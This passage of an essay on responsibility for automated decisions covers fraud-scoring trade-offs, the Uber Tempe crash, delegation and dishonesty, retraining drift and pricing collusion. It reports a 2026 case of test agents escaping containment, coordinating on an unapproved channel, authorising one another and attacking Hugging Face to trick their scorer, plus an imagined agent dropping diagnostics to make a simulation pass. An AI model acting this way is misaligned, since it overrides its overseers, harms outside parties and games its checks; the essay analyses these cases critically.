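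Limits also affect fairness between groups. Suppose the agency has two offices and lets each suspend 900 honest people a month. Suspending h honest people stops £18,000√h of fraud at the first office and £6,000√h at the second, where fraud is rarer. The implied prices are £300 and £100, so the agency accepts harm to honest claimants at the second office for a third of the return. If it set one limit of 1,800 for both offices, the software would equalise the prices at about £224 by suspending 1,620 honest people at the first office and 180 at the second. This would stop about £85,000 more fraud a month, but honest claimants at the first office would bear nine times as many of the errors. The agency could defend either equal limits or equal prices, but it can't have both. If nobody discusses the choice, the person who writes the limit makes it by entering one number or two.

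### What the target leaves out

The example so far assumes that the software has data on how much fraud it stopped. In practice it would have to learn from something the agency records, such as money that the agency suspended and never had to pay back. This is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing the agency cares about. It mostly tracks fraud, but it also includes money withheld from honest claimants who don't appeal. If a fifth of the 2,500 wrongly suspended people never appeal, and each claim is worth £800, the agency would record an extra £400,000 of "fraud" stopped.

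Even a generous weight on hardship can fail to correct this, because the records class those 500 people as successes and deduct nothing for them. Worse, an optimiser that can predict who will appeal scores better by suspending people who won't, perhaps because they are ill or read English poorly. No one at the agency wanted that, but somebody chose the records and, in doing so, decided what counts as a fraud.

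Susienka's *Bearing the Moral Weight* gives a similar example from banking. A bank may care more about avoiding bad loans than about assessing each applicant's risk accurately, though people may assume that accurate assessment is its credit model's aim. The bank may therefore accept a model that turns away some low-risk borrowers along with the risky ones. Making the model more accurate by the bank's measure wouldn't make it fairer to those low-risk borrowers, because their exclusion isn't a malfunction.

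A proxy can fail in scientific work too. In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, DeBardeleben (2026) imagines an AI agent assigned to rescue a physics simulation that keeps failing. The agent could get the run to finish by loosening a numerical tolerance or by dropping the diagnostic check that shows something is wrong. Either change meets the target of a completed run but can hide the evidence that the scientists needed. The person who set the target probably never considered whether a completed run was worth more than a failed run that revealed the problem.

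### One second in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car with an automated driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had built the system and installed it in a Volvo XC90. The most complete account is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). It shows engineers using a handful of settings to make the kind of trade-off described above, between braking too often and braking too late.

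Braking hard for every plastic bag is unpleasant and can be dangerous, and a system in development often detects hazards that aren't there. Uber limited these false alarms in several ways. Its engineers defined an emergency as a situation in which the car could avoid a collision only by decelerating at more than 7 metres per second squared, or by changing its deceleration faster than 5 metres per second cubed. When the system detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and searched for another path. It did not warn the human operator during that second, although Uber was relying on the operator to take over.

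If the car could still avoid the collision within those two limits, the system braked as hard as they allowed. If it couldn't, the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. It would not brake hard just to make the impact less severe, even if that meant hitting a person at 40 mph instead of 20.

Uber also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber's radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's, and the car's brake module could not rank commands from two systems. In the autumn of 2017, Uber cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, which let it put more cars on the road.

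The system had trouble recognising Herzberg because it did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving across the road.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | 44 | The operator looks down |
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
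| 5.2 | 44.6 | The laser sensor picks her up as an unknown object, which the system predicts will stay still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 44.8 to 44.7 | The classification alternates between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | The system classifies her as a bicycle, and soon predicts that she will travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | She is an unknown object again, now partly in the car's lane, and the system plans to steer round her |
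| 1.2 | 43.2 | She is a bicycle in the car's path. Steering round her is no longer possible, and the one-second delay begins |
| About 1 | 43 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | The delay ends. An alert sounds and the system starts a plan for gradual slowing |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | The operator turns the wheel |
| 0.7 after impact | 37 | The operator brakes |

The car was already losing a little speed because it was due to turn right at the next junction.

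The car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the one-second delay began. A rough calculation suggests that constant braking at the system's maximum from that moment would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 17 mph. But the smoothness setting limited how quickly deceleration could build up, which would have kept the impact speed above 30 mph even without the delay. The setting therefore mattered nearly as much as the delay, and removing only one of them would have made little difference.

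Volvo simulated how its own system would have performed. The car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked ideally, but when an independent research centre tested the same model of car on a track, using a dummy with a bicycle, the car also either stopped in time or slowed a great deal.

After the crash, Uber removed the one-second delay, quadrupled the limit on how fast deceleration could build up (from 5 to 20), let the system brake hard to soften an impact, and kept Volvo's braking switched on. It told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased. Uber was by then testing at no more than 25 mph, so the original settings may still have had some benefit at 45 mph. But the result suggests that Uber had greatly limited emergency braking to keep the ride smooth without finding out whether it needed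 to.

The operator also played a large part in the death. She was streaming a television show on her phone, against company rules, and looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving on public roads. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and react in time to prevent the crash. Its statement of probable cause puts the operator's failure to watch the road first. It lists as contributing factors Uber's poor assessment of risks, its weak supervision of operators and its failure to guard against people's well-known tendency to stop watching automation that usually works. It also lists Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's lax oversight of testing. The NTSB investigates causes and does not assign fault, so the order is not a ranking of blame.

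The criminal law divided responsibility more starkly. In March 2019, eight months before the board adopted its report, the county attorney reviewing the case announced that she had found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation.

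The operator had the power to prevent the death and broke a rule that existed for that purpose, so this isn't a pure case of what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. But she didn't choose the one-second delay, the missing warning, the disabled brakes or working alone. Uber had cameras pointing at its operators and rarely looked at the recordings, even though its few checks had caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule in less than a year. The people who made these choices had much more time to think than she did, and no criminal court has asked any of them to justify the settings.

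### Setting a goal instead of giving an order

The engineers in Tempe were trying to make a car drive well, and the choice of settings looks more like a misjudgement than a way of evading guilt. There is good experimental evidence on the separate question of whether people behave worse when they can give a machine a goal without specifying how to reach it.

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) used a standard test of cheating. Participants saw the result of a die roll in private, reported it, and earned one US cent for each point reported. Over ten rolls, an honest person would earn about 35 cents on average, and someone who always reported a six would earn 60.

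In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people to one of four conditions. The first group reported their die rolls themselves. The second gave a machine explicit rules, stating which number to report for each face of the die. The third trained the machine by choosing one of three sets of example reports, which were honest, sometimes inflated or always six. The fourth set a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit", with five notches in between. In the second study, which had 801 participants, those in the delegation conditions could choose whether to delegate, and about half did.

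| How people acted | Share behaving honestly (both studies, approximate) |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Gave the machine explicit rules | 75% |
| Chose training examples | 50% |
| Set a goal on the dial | 15% |

The dial is an explicit trade-off weight, with truth at one end and money at the other. Most people would not lie for a few cents, but most would turn the dial some way towards profit. Köbis and colleagues explain this by people's dislike of seeing themselves as dishonest. A vague instruction lets them benefit from cheating without saying how to cheat. The researchers did not expect honesty to fall in the explicit-rules condition, where participants had to spell out each false report, but it did. It seems that merely having someone or something else do the reporting also reduces honesty.

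Honesty took a different form in each condition, so the percentages are hard to compare directly, but the main results held when the researchers analysed the reported numbers instead. The second study also compares people who chose to delegate with people who could not, and those who chose to delegate may have been readier to cheat. The first study avoids that problem because it assigned people to conditions at random, and its results were almost the same.

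In a further study, 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human agent and an AI language model. The participants classified about a quarter of their instructions as asking for some cheating, and the study found no evidence that they asked the model to cheat more than the human. The interface seems to matter more than whether the agent is a machine, because people who write instructions have to put what they want into words.

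When told to cheat on every roll, the human agents often refused and reported honestly, even though they earned more by complying. Three of the four language models complied with 98% of such instructions and the fourth with 79%. All four models date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages may not hold for current systems. Of the honesty reminders tested, the most effective was an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's own instructions. Such a ban helps only if somebody has foreseen the particular form of cheating. The chance that a subordinate will refuse a dubious instruction is a check on officials, and it weakens when the subordinate is software.

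The researchers measured what participants did and did not ask anyone how much blame they deserved. The results give no reason to think that people who turned the dial deserved less blame than people who lied outright. If anything, they suggest the opposite. When the researchers asked a separate group what a machine trained on each set of examples would do, the most common answers were correct, so people who picked the all-sixes examples probably knew what the machine would do. They also had control over the choice, even if the arrangement let them feel that they hadn't quite lied. The stakes were only a few cents and there was no identifiable victim, so a minister who tells an agency to cut fraud losses by a tenth is in a very different position. But the minister is also setting a dial, and shouldn't take a clear conscience as evidence of having done nothing wrong.

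### Where is the moment of decision?

Åke Elden argued in 2026 that continuous probabilistic optimisation removes the discrete moments at which responsibility can appear. When a caseworker refuses a claim, there is a point at which she could still have approved it, and someone can later ask her why she didn't. During training, by contrast, a model's parameters shift repeatedly by tiny amounts, and none of those shifts is a decision about anyone. In use, the model computes a probability. If responsibility needs a point at which somebody could have acted differently, the process may not contain one.

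People make identifiable decisions before and after a model is trained, even though the process inside the software is largely continuous and nobody could find the training step at which the model "decided" that a sudden rise in income looks like fraud. Someone at the agency approved the objective and the records that defined success. Someone ended the training, judged the result good enough and picked a release date, and each month someone left the system running. The outcome is also a discrete event, because a payment either goes out or doesn't, however smoothly the score varies. In Tempe, the car's software suppressed braking for one second because people at Uber had specified that duration.

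DeBardeleben makes the same point about a much more autonomous system. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions over several days, and no human directed them individually. OpenAI had nevertheless told the system to pursue advanced attacks, reduced its tendency to refuse them and relied on containment that failed. DeBardeleben objects to the phrase "went rogue" because the system was still pursuing the objective OpenAI had given it. He thinks the useful question is how a system pursuing a benchmark score came to have real power over other people's computers, and that the answer lies in choices OpenAI made before the run began.

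Often several people make these choices over many months, so the problem of many hands remains. This problem is smaller than the one Elden describes, because there are decisions to investigate.

Sarma (2026) argues in *Agency and Architectural Limits* that optimisers can't be governed by norms. Unlike a rule such as "do not output X", which can be written out in advance, a norm has to guide conduct in situations nobody foresaw. An example is not asserting something without good evidence. Sarma says a system governed by norms must be able to hold some boundaries as absolute instead of trading them against other goods. It must also be able to stop when it is about to cross one, because going on is impermissible, even if going on has the highest expected value.

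Sarma then looks at how developers train language models from human feedback. People rank the model's answers, a second model learns from those rankings to give each answer a single score, and the developers adjust the first model to maximise that score. Accuracy, politeness and safety must all count towards the same score, so the system can trade each for the others. Sarma concludes that better training cannot solve this, because the problem is built into optimisation.

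Optimisation can limit a harm instead of weighing it against savings. If the agency's software may suspend at most 2,500 honest people, no saving, however large, allows it to suspend another. The worry about a single scale, like the one about weights, arises when the objective instead counts a wrongful suspension as a £180 loss, because a large enough saving will then always justify one more. With a limit, the multiplier measures how much more the agency could save if the limit were slightly looser, but the software still can't exceed it. Sarma rejects infinite penalties as mathematically unstable and still a form of maximising, but a constraint differs from a penalty because it rules options out before the software compares them.

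The inference from training to capacity is also shaky. A model trained on one number doesn't necessarily weigh everything on one scale when it answers. Natural selection works on something close to a single quantity, reproductive success, and it produced human beings, whom Sarma takes as the standard case of norm-governed agents. Sarma holds that human thinking uses optimisation without being wholly determined by it. If so, whether the same is true of a trained model depends on what goes on inside it, which a description of its training can't establish by itself.

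Another problem is Sarma's example of an aircraft in a storm whose instruments begin to contradict each other. The autopilot carries on optimising, while the human pilot sees that it is no longer permissible to continue. Real autopilots often disconnect instead, as happened on Air France flight 447 in 2009 when the airspeed readings became inconsistent. Sarma could fairly reply that engineers wrote that response as a rule, and that it would be useless against a danger they had not thought of. The claim that fixed rules cannot cover every danger is more modest, and it seems to be true.

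Even if the whole argument succeeded, it wouldn't dilute anyone's responsibility. Sarma concludes that organisations should treat these systems as sophisticated instruments and stop relying on them as if they were colleagues with professional standards. An organisation that chooses to hand judgement to an instrument is solely responsible for the result.

### Would a gap sometimes be welcome?

The philosopher John Danaher argues that it is sometimes partly a benefit when nobody answers for a harm, though most of this debate assumes it is bad. His argument concerns tragic choices, in which every option seriously wrongs someone and even the best one leaves the person who took it with something to regret. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients who need it faces such a choice. Whichever patient she chooses, the other's family may blame her and she may blame herself, though she could not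 have saved both. Danaher thinks that handing such choices to machines can relieve people of a real burden, even though it leaves a gap in responsibility.

The main reply is that the patient is owed a decision made by a person. Susienka argues that when someone loses access to life-saving treatment or goes to prison for life, respect for them requires that somebody who understands what is at stake make the decision and tell them about it. She calls this bearing the moral weight. It demands more than having someone to blame for mistakes, because in her view something is missing even when the machine's decision is correct and every expert would agree with it. She thinks the people who hand over the decision also lose something, because taking responsibility for one another is part of their own dignity. She limits her argument to roles that carry a duty of care, such as doctor, judge and fellow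 citizen, and wants public debate to settle which decisions in those roles it should cover.

Danaher could answer that this is hard on the doctor. She may decide worse because she is exhausted or frightened of the family, and it isn't obvious that her suffering does the patient any good. That seems a fair point about distress, but it is less convincing about responsibility, because a machine can only allocate ventilators if someone has specified what it should maximise. Maximising lives saved and maximising years of life saved will often favour different patients, and the second will usually favour the young. Whoever picks between them makes the tragic choice for every future pair of patients at once, in an office, where it hurts less. That may be a better place to make it, because a committee has time to hear objections and can publish its reasons. The doctor can then follow the committee's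 policy without having to choose between the two people in front of her. The families can still ask the committee why it chose as it did, so relieving the doctor doesn't create a responsibility gap.

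## What changes when systems keep learning or act on one another

A committee can answer for the rule it publishes only while that rule is in use. Many systems learn from new data after release, and whoever approved the original rule may know nothing about the current one. Other systems keep their rules but act on one another's outputs, which can produce results that nobody designed. In both cases a harm becomes harder to explain, but that doesn't mean anyone is less responsible for it.

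### How a rule drifts away from its approval

Suppose the benefits agency's model now retrains itself every month. The first version learned from a random audit, in which investigators checked claims whatever their score. Income appeared to double in 7.5% of the fraudulent claims and 2% of the honest ones. As before, the vendor's training file contains equal numbers of fraudulent and honest claims, so a claim with a doubled income and nothing else unusual about it scores

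7.5 / (7.5 + 2) = 0.79

The manager reviews this version and approves it with the cut-off at 0.80. Under this rule, a woman whose employer reports her wages twice keeps her money.

Once the model is in use, investigators look only at the claims it flags. In the first month they find 1,600 of the 2,000 frauds. These include 144 of the 150 frauds with a doubled income, because a doubled income gives a claim most of the score it needs to be flagged. Doubled incomes therefore appear in 9% of the frauds found. The 400 frauds the model missed are labelled honest in the next training file, since nobody found anything wrong with them.

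When the model retrains on this file, a doubled income looks more typical of fraud than it is, and the same claim now scores 9 / (9 + 2) = 0.82. The second version also gives less weight to the signs of other kinds of fraud, because so many of the missed cases are labeled honest. It finds only 1,500 frauds, including all 150 with a doubled income, which raises the share of detected frauds with a doubled income to 10%. The third version is in use when the woman's employer reports her wages twice.

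| Version | Where its examples of fraud came from | Share with a doubled income | Score for a claim like hers | Result at t = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (approved) | A random audit | 7.5% | 0.79 | Paid |
| 2 | Claims that version 1 flagged | 9% | 0.82 | Suspended |
| 3 | Claims that version 2 flagged | 10% | 0.83 | Suspended |

Neither the manager's cut-off nor the fraudsters' behaviour changed. If 1,400 honest claimants a month have an income that has doubled but nothing else unusual, the first update alone raises wrongful suspensions from 4,900 to 6,300.

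The agency's figures could easily hide this. The model flagged every fraud on record, so its recorded catch rate is 100%, even though its true catch rate has fallen from 80% to 75%. A manager who sees detected frauds drop from 1,600 to 1,500 might conclude that the system is deterring people. The number of suspended people whom investigators later clear would be a better warning, because it rises by more than a quarter.

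The agency could weaken the loop by continuing to investigate some claims at random, without suspending them. Version 1 misses 400 frauds among the 93,500 claims it pays, so a random check of 1,000 of those claims would find about four. Finding 50 would take a year and put about 12,000 people, nearly all of them honest, through an investigation. An agency might reasonably decide against that, but it would then be choosing to train the model on claims the model itself had flagged.

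The manager can truthfully say that the agency would have paid this woman under the rule they approved. Matthias would add that no manual could have listed what the model would later do to her, which is true of her exact score. But statisticians have long known that drawing conclusions only from the cases people chose to examine can bias the results. People at the agency chose to switch on monthly retraining and to record uninvestigated claims as honest. Anyone who approves a model that retrains itself is approving a way of making rules, and should ask how it will use its own results. The manager's excuse holds only if somebody concealed the retraining or misdescribed it.

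### Version records and limits on change

To test that excuse, the agency needs a copy of every version, with its training data, cut-off, release date and the name of the person who released it. It also needs to log which version decided each claim. An investigator can then run the woman's claim through version 1, get 0.79, and show that the updates cost her the money. If the agency has overwritten version 1, nobody can show this. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, argue that systems should write such logs when they act, in a form nobody can later alter. They think an explanation the system produces afterwards is an inadequate substitute, because it may be false.

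Records help people to find out what happened, but they don't prevent it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a way to control updates in advance. A manufacturer that significantly changes its device normally has to apply to the regulator again, which is awkward for software that is supposed to improve as it gathers data. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), its current guidance on AI-enabled devices, lets the manufacturer submit a plan for future changes with its original application. The plan has three parts:

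- a description of the changes that the manufacturer intends to make
- the methods it will use to develop, validate and implement them
- an assessment of their impact

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If it accepts both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application for each one. Plans are available on all three main routes to market, from comparison with a device already on sale to full approval for the riskiest devices. Some modifications still require a new submission, and the guidance includes a flowchart for identifying them (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The law firm Knobbe Martens points out that the guidance does not itself create legally enforceable duties. Congress did, however, give the plans a basis in statute in 2022.

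A similar plan for the benefits agency might let the model adjust the weight of its existing inputs each month, but forbid new data sources and any change to the cut-off. Before each release, the data team would test the update on a fixed set of claims from a random audit, and would block the update if it flagged more than 5.5% of the honest claims. Version 2 flags 6,300 of 98,000 honest claimants, or 6.4%, so it would fail the test, and a person would have to examine it before it suspended anyone.

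If the plan compared each update only with the version before it, and allowed the error rate to rise by 0.2 percentage points each time, twelve updates could raise the rate from 5% to 7.4% without breaking the limit. The agency can prevent this by comparing every update with the version that the manager approved. The choice of test claims matters just as much, because a test set built from past suspensions would contain none of the 1,400 people whom version 1 paid and version 2 suspends, and version 2 might well pass.

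A plan that governs changes to the model can also fail to cover changes in the world. If duplicate wage reports became more common, an unchanged model would suspend many more honest people.

Even under a well-designed plan, an update can stay within every limit and still harm someone whom the earlier version would have paid. Whoever approved the plan accepted a range of possible rules without knowing which one would be in force, much as the manager accepted an error rate without knowing whom it would affect. It seems fair to hold the approver responsible for how wide the range was, and the data team responsible for running the tests honestly. But this division of responsibility depends on the limits being hard to change. The FDA, an outside body, can reject a manufacturer's plan, whereas a benefits agency that writes its own plan can loosen it whenever an update fails.

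### Harm from systems that each follow their instructions

A plan for one model may leave out the other systems that use its output. Suppose the city's housing office opens an inquiry into any tenant whose fraud score at the benefits agency reaches 0.70. The agency's model treats an open inquiry as a sign of fraud and multiplies the odds by 1.7. A claimant scores 0.74, which is too low for a suspension but high enough for the housing office to open an inquiry. The inquiry raises her odds of fraud from 2.85 to 4.84 and her score to 0.83, so the agency suspends her payments.

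Neither office has learned anything new about her since the day before. The housing office's rule is sensible if the agency's scores are reliable, and the agency's rule is sensible if inquiries rest on separate evidence. Together, the rules let the agency count its own suspicion as independent evidence. This is emergent behaviour, a pattern that comes from the interaction of several systems and that nobody designed them to produce.

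Automated systems can produce extreme results by acting on one another even if none of them learns. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two Amazon sellers were each asking more than a million dollars for a new copy of a textbook on fly development. He worked out that one seller set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, while the other charged about 1.27 times the first seller's price. Each round of updates multiplied both prices by about 1.27, and one eventually passed $23 million. Either formula would have been harmless if the other seller's price had been fixed.

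Ordinary prices that are somewhat too high are harder for buyers to avoid than a $23 million textbook. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), the economists Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello studied this harm by letting two pricing programs compete in a simulated market for hundreds of thousands of rounds. In each round, both programs chose from 15 possible prices based on the previous round's prices. Each kept a running estimate of how much long-term profit each choice would bring its own firm, and experimented less over time. The programs could not communicate and had not been told to cooperate.

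Each unit cost 1 to produce. Ordinary competition would have led to a price of about 1.47, and a monopolist selling both products would have charged about 1.92. The economists measured the outcome with a profit gain:

Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N)

Here π is the programs' average profit, π_N is the profit under competition and π_M is the profit under monopoly. The measure is 0 under full competition and 1 under full monopoly. In the main experiment it averaged about 0.85, which in this market means profits about 44% above the competitive level. The measure averaged 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four.

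To test whether the programs were just bad at competing, the economists forced one to cut its price for a single round. The other program cut its price too, which made the first cut unprofitable, and both prices rose back over the next few rounds. People who fix prices deter discounts in much the same way, but no one at either imaginary firm had thought of it.

This market was far simpler than a real one, and few firms could wait hundreds of thousands of rounds for their software to settle. The study shows that such an outcome is possible but gives little indication of how common it is. Some evidence comes from real markets. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024) studied German petrol stations and found that, where two or three stations competed locally, margins rose only if all of them had adopted pricing software. They had no list of adopters, so they inferred adoption from changes in how each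 station set its prices.

Each firm in such a market can say that it only told its program to pursue its own profit, but it could have tested the program against a copy of itself, capped its margins or used a different program. Both firms help cause the high prices, because the pattern needs two programs that respond to each other. Whether they should have foreseen it depends on when it happened. A small retailer could plausibly have claimed to be surprised in 2015, but a company that sells pricing software today has much less excuse for not checking.

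### Tracing a failure through a group of agents

Companies also connect language models into groups of programs called agents. One agent might plan a task, a second search for information and a third check the result. Because one agent's output becomes another's input, errors can spread and grow. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, a literature review by Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026), cites this as one reason failures in such groups are hard to attribute.

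In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), Zhang and colleagues tried to measure how hard it is to find the agent and step responsible for a failure. Their benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 logs of failed runs by groups of agents, some assembled by software and others designed by hand. People marked the responsible agent and step in each log, and the researchers then asked language models to find them. The best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in only 14.2%.

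Researchers have since proposed many new methods, and *DeFA* (2026) gives a useful baseline for judging them. It reports how three language models perform on the same 184 logs when they read one step at a time. The models named the right agent in 41% to 47% of cases and the exact step in 22% to 27%. They came within three steps of the mistake in about 60%. These figures are hard to compare directly with those from 2025 because the models and procedure differ, and more elaborate methods may do better. But a tool that often narrows a long log to a few steps could already give an investigator some help.

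Naming the agent that caused a failure is easier than naming the step, because an agent may act many times in one run. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that a model can pick the wrong step and still get credit for the right agent. Tests can also be easier than real investigations. *BLADE* (2026) therefore withholds the correct answer to the original task, since people investigating a real failure may not know what the right result would have been.

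The answer key also has problems. These benchmarks are generally designed to identify the decisive error, which *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) defines as the earliest critical error that causes the failure. If an agent at the benefits agency copies the wrong wage record at step 3, and a second agent, whose only task is to check records, passes it at step 9, the copying agent made the decisive error under this definition. A manager trying to prevent a repeat might reasonably care more about the failed check.

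Researchers have tried to make the labels more reliable. Who&When Pro, a larger benchmark that *ReCast* (2026) describes, contains 12,326 failed runs from 15 agent frameworks. Its creators inserted an error into successful runs and kept only those that then failed, so they know the inserted error caused the failure. Real failures often involve several mistakes that each matter, and even in Who&When Pro some runs have more than one acceptable answer, according to *DeFA*.

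In these papers, the "responsible agent" is the piece of software that caused the failure. Even a tool that identified it with perfect accuracy would not show who chose that software, gave it access to the records or decided that one check was enough. The organisation running the agents is still responsible for the harm if it cannot identify the cause because its tool finds the right step only 14% of the time.

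Tracing matters more when the agents belong to different organisations. When one organisation runs every agent, an outsider already knows which organisation to approach. But if the benefits agency and the housing office keep separate logs, the claimant may be unable to tell which of them to complain to, and each can plausibly blame the other. Poor tracing can then protect people from answering for a harm they are partly responsible for.

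### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI ran every agent that took part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the findings of the research groups METR and Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately used a message board OpenAI had not approved, and about 700 joined the attack. The agents exchanged 70,000 messages in total, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

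OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that it had told its models to pursue advanced attacks, made them less likely to refuse, and left its usual safeguards off so that it could measure their full ability. But it had not told them to attack a real company. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that in many of the earlier training environments, staff had not enabled internet access or communication between agents. It describes the result as "dangerous actions that no human directed". Outsiders cannot fully check what the instructions covered, because OpenAI had not published the exact prompt when Forlini reported on it in August.

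The agents' influence on one another makes this a case of emergent behaviour. In one log, an agent wrote in its reasoning that its instructions covered the test target and not an outside company, and it paused. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, although no person had authorised it to permit anything. The logs also show that the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the test's scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI later reported that its version of the scorer didn't include the check that worried them, so the attack gained them no points.

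Commentators immediately disagreed about how to describe this. The social scientist Hannes Cools told the Associated Press, in a story The Philadelphia Inquirer ran as *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026), that switching off safeguards "is a human decision". Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher, said that the system did the hack "all by itself, as far as we can tell". Both can be right, because Shea-Blymyer was describing how the attack unfolded, while Cools was asking who had made it possible. Medsker and Virmani trace this kind of confusion to the word "autonomous", which engineers use for software that runs without step-by-step direction and philosophers use for beings that can govern themselves by principles.

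What people at OpenAI knew, and when, is a harder question. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) compiles a timeline from the published reports, whose main points follow.

| Date (2026) | What people at OpenAI saw or did |
|---|---|
| 26 May | A team sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission, but does not stop it |
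| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | A second alert reveals a serious compromise of an internal system |
| 7 July | After partial repairs, OpenAI resumes the tests |
| 10–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI confirms that its models were involved |
| 29 July | Staff find one last copy of a model still running |

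OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July alert did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although another team had seen signs of it in May. This is the problem of many hands within one company, since one group had the knowledge and another had the power to act on it. That may partly excuse individual leaders, but it excuses the company much less, because the company decides how its teams share warnings.

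Nguyen and colleagues argue that these were conventional safeguard failures, for which a company can be held accountable, and that talk of "rogue" agents helps OpenAI prepare its defence. Their argument is persuasive about July but less clearly so about May, when the first agent to use a channel that nobody had provided may have been a real surprise. The May incident is probably the closest the case comes to Matthias's responsibility gap. Six weeks passed between the team's observation and the decision to resume testing. Warnings are easier to recognise afterwards, but OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner.

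The independent investigation cannot settle this, because its agreement with OpenAI excluded assessing how well the safeguards and the company's response worked. METR and Redwood examined about 1,300 transcripts, almost all from 7 to 13 July. The public therefore has a detailed outside account of what the agents did, but relies heavily on OpenAI for what its staff knew in May and June.

Forlini writes that OpenAI "publicly claimed responsibility" on 21 July. In its statement that day, OpenAI attributed the incident to its models and listed the repairs it was making, but did not admit fault. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that a campaign group sued the company in September under California's computer-access law, and that OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". In the terms used for the benefits case, OpenAI has accepted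 causal responsibility and given at least a partial account of its conduct, while contesting liability.

California's attorney general filed a separate lawsuit in November. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state alleges OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without necessary safeguards. A company spokesperson replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. The state's claims are about the company's conduct and its public statements, so proving them should not require working out which of the 700 agents made the decisive move. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that no court has ruled on the allegations.

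## How human approval becomes nominal

Nobody approved the individual steps of the attack on Hugging Face. At the benefits agency, a caseworker confirms every suspension, and the agency records the caseworker's name and the time. Many laws and policies rely on this kind of confirmation to keep a person responsible for what an automated system does. But an agency's records look the same whether or not the person confirming had a real chance to judge the case.

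### Authority without understanding

In some software companies, AI agents write changes to a program, automated tests check each change, and a human reviewer approves it before release. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) argues that this arrangement breaks down when the agents produce changes faster than people can understand them. The reviewer still has to approve every change but no longer has time to read the code.

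Their model depends on two terms. A person has authority over a decision if the organisation recognises their right to make it take effect, whether or not they understand it. A person has capacity if, in the time available, they can work out what the decision rests on and how it could go wrong, well enough to justify holding them responsible for it. A responsibility vacuum exists for a decision D when

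D has taken effect, and no person or body has both authority over D and capacity for D.

Let G be the rate at which decisions arrive for approval and H the rate at which people can properly check them. While G is no greater than H, reviewers can understand what they approve. Romanchuk and Bondar claim that once G exceeds H by some factor τ, checks no longer determine what gets approved, and approval becomes a ritual. τ depends on the complexity of the decisions and the reviewers' skill and tools.

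The argument assumes five conditions, and the benefits agency meets all of them.

| Condition | At the benefits agency |
|---|---|
| G can exceed any fixed H | The software can flag any number of claims |
| Every decision needs a recorded human approval | A caseworker clicks to confirm each suspension |
| Nobody owns the decisions as a batch | The manager set t, but nobody has to answer for the month's suspensions as a whole |
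| The organisation favours speed over careful checking | Caseworkers get sixty files an hour |
| Authority attaches to single decisions | Each suspension carries one caseworker's name |

The paper is conceptual, with schematic examples and no measurements of G, H or τ. Romanchuk and Bondar say that the claim needs no empirical validation. That is true of the basic logic, because if more decisions arrive than anyone can check and every one is still signed, some must be signed without being checked. But we would need evidence to know how many organisations meet the five conditions, and whether review collapses suddenly, as Romanchuk and Bondar claim, or gets worse gradually.

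### Fifteen minutes or ninety seconds

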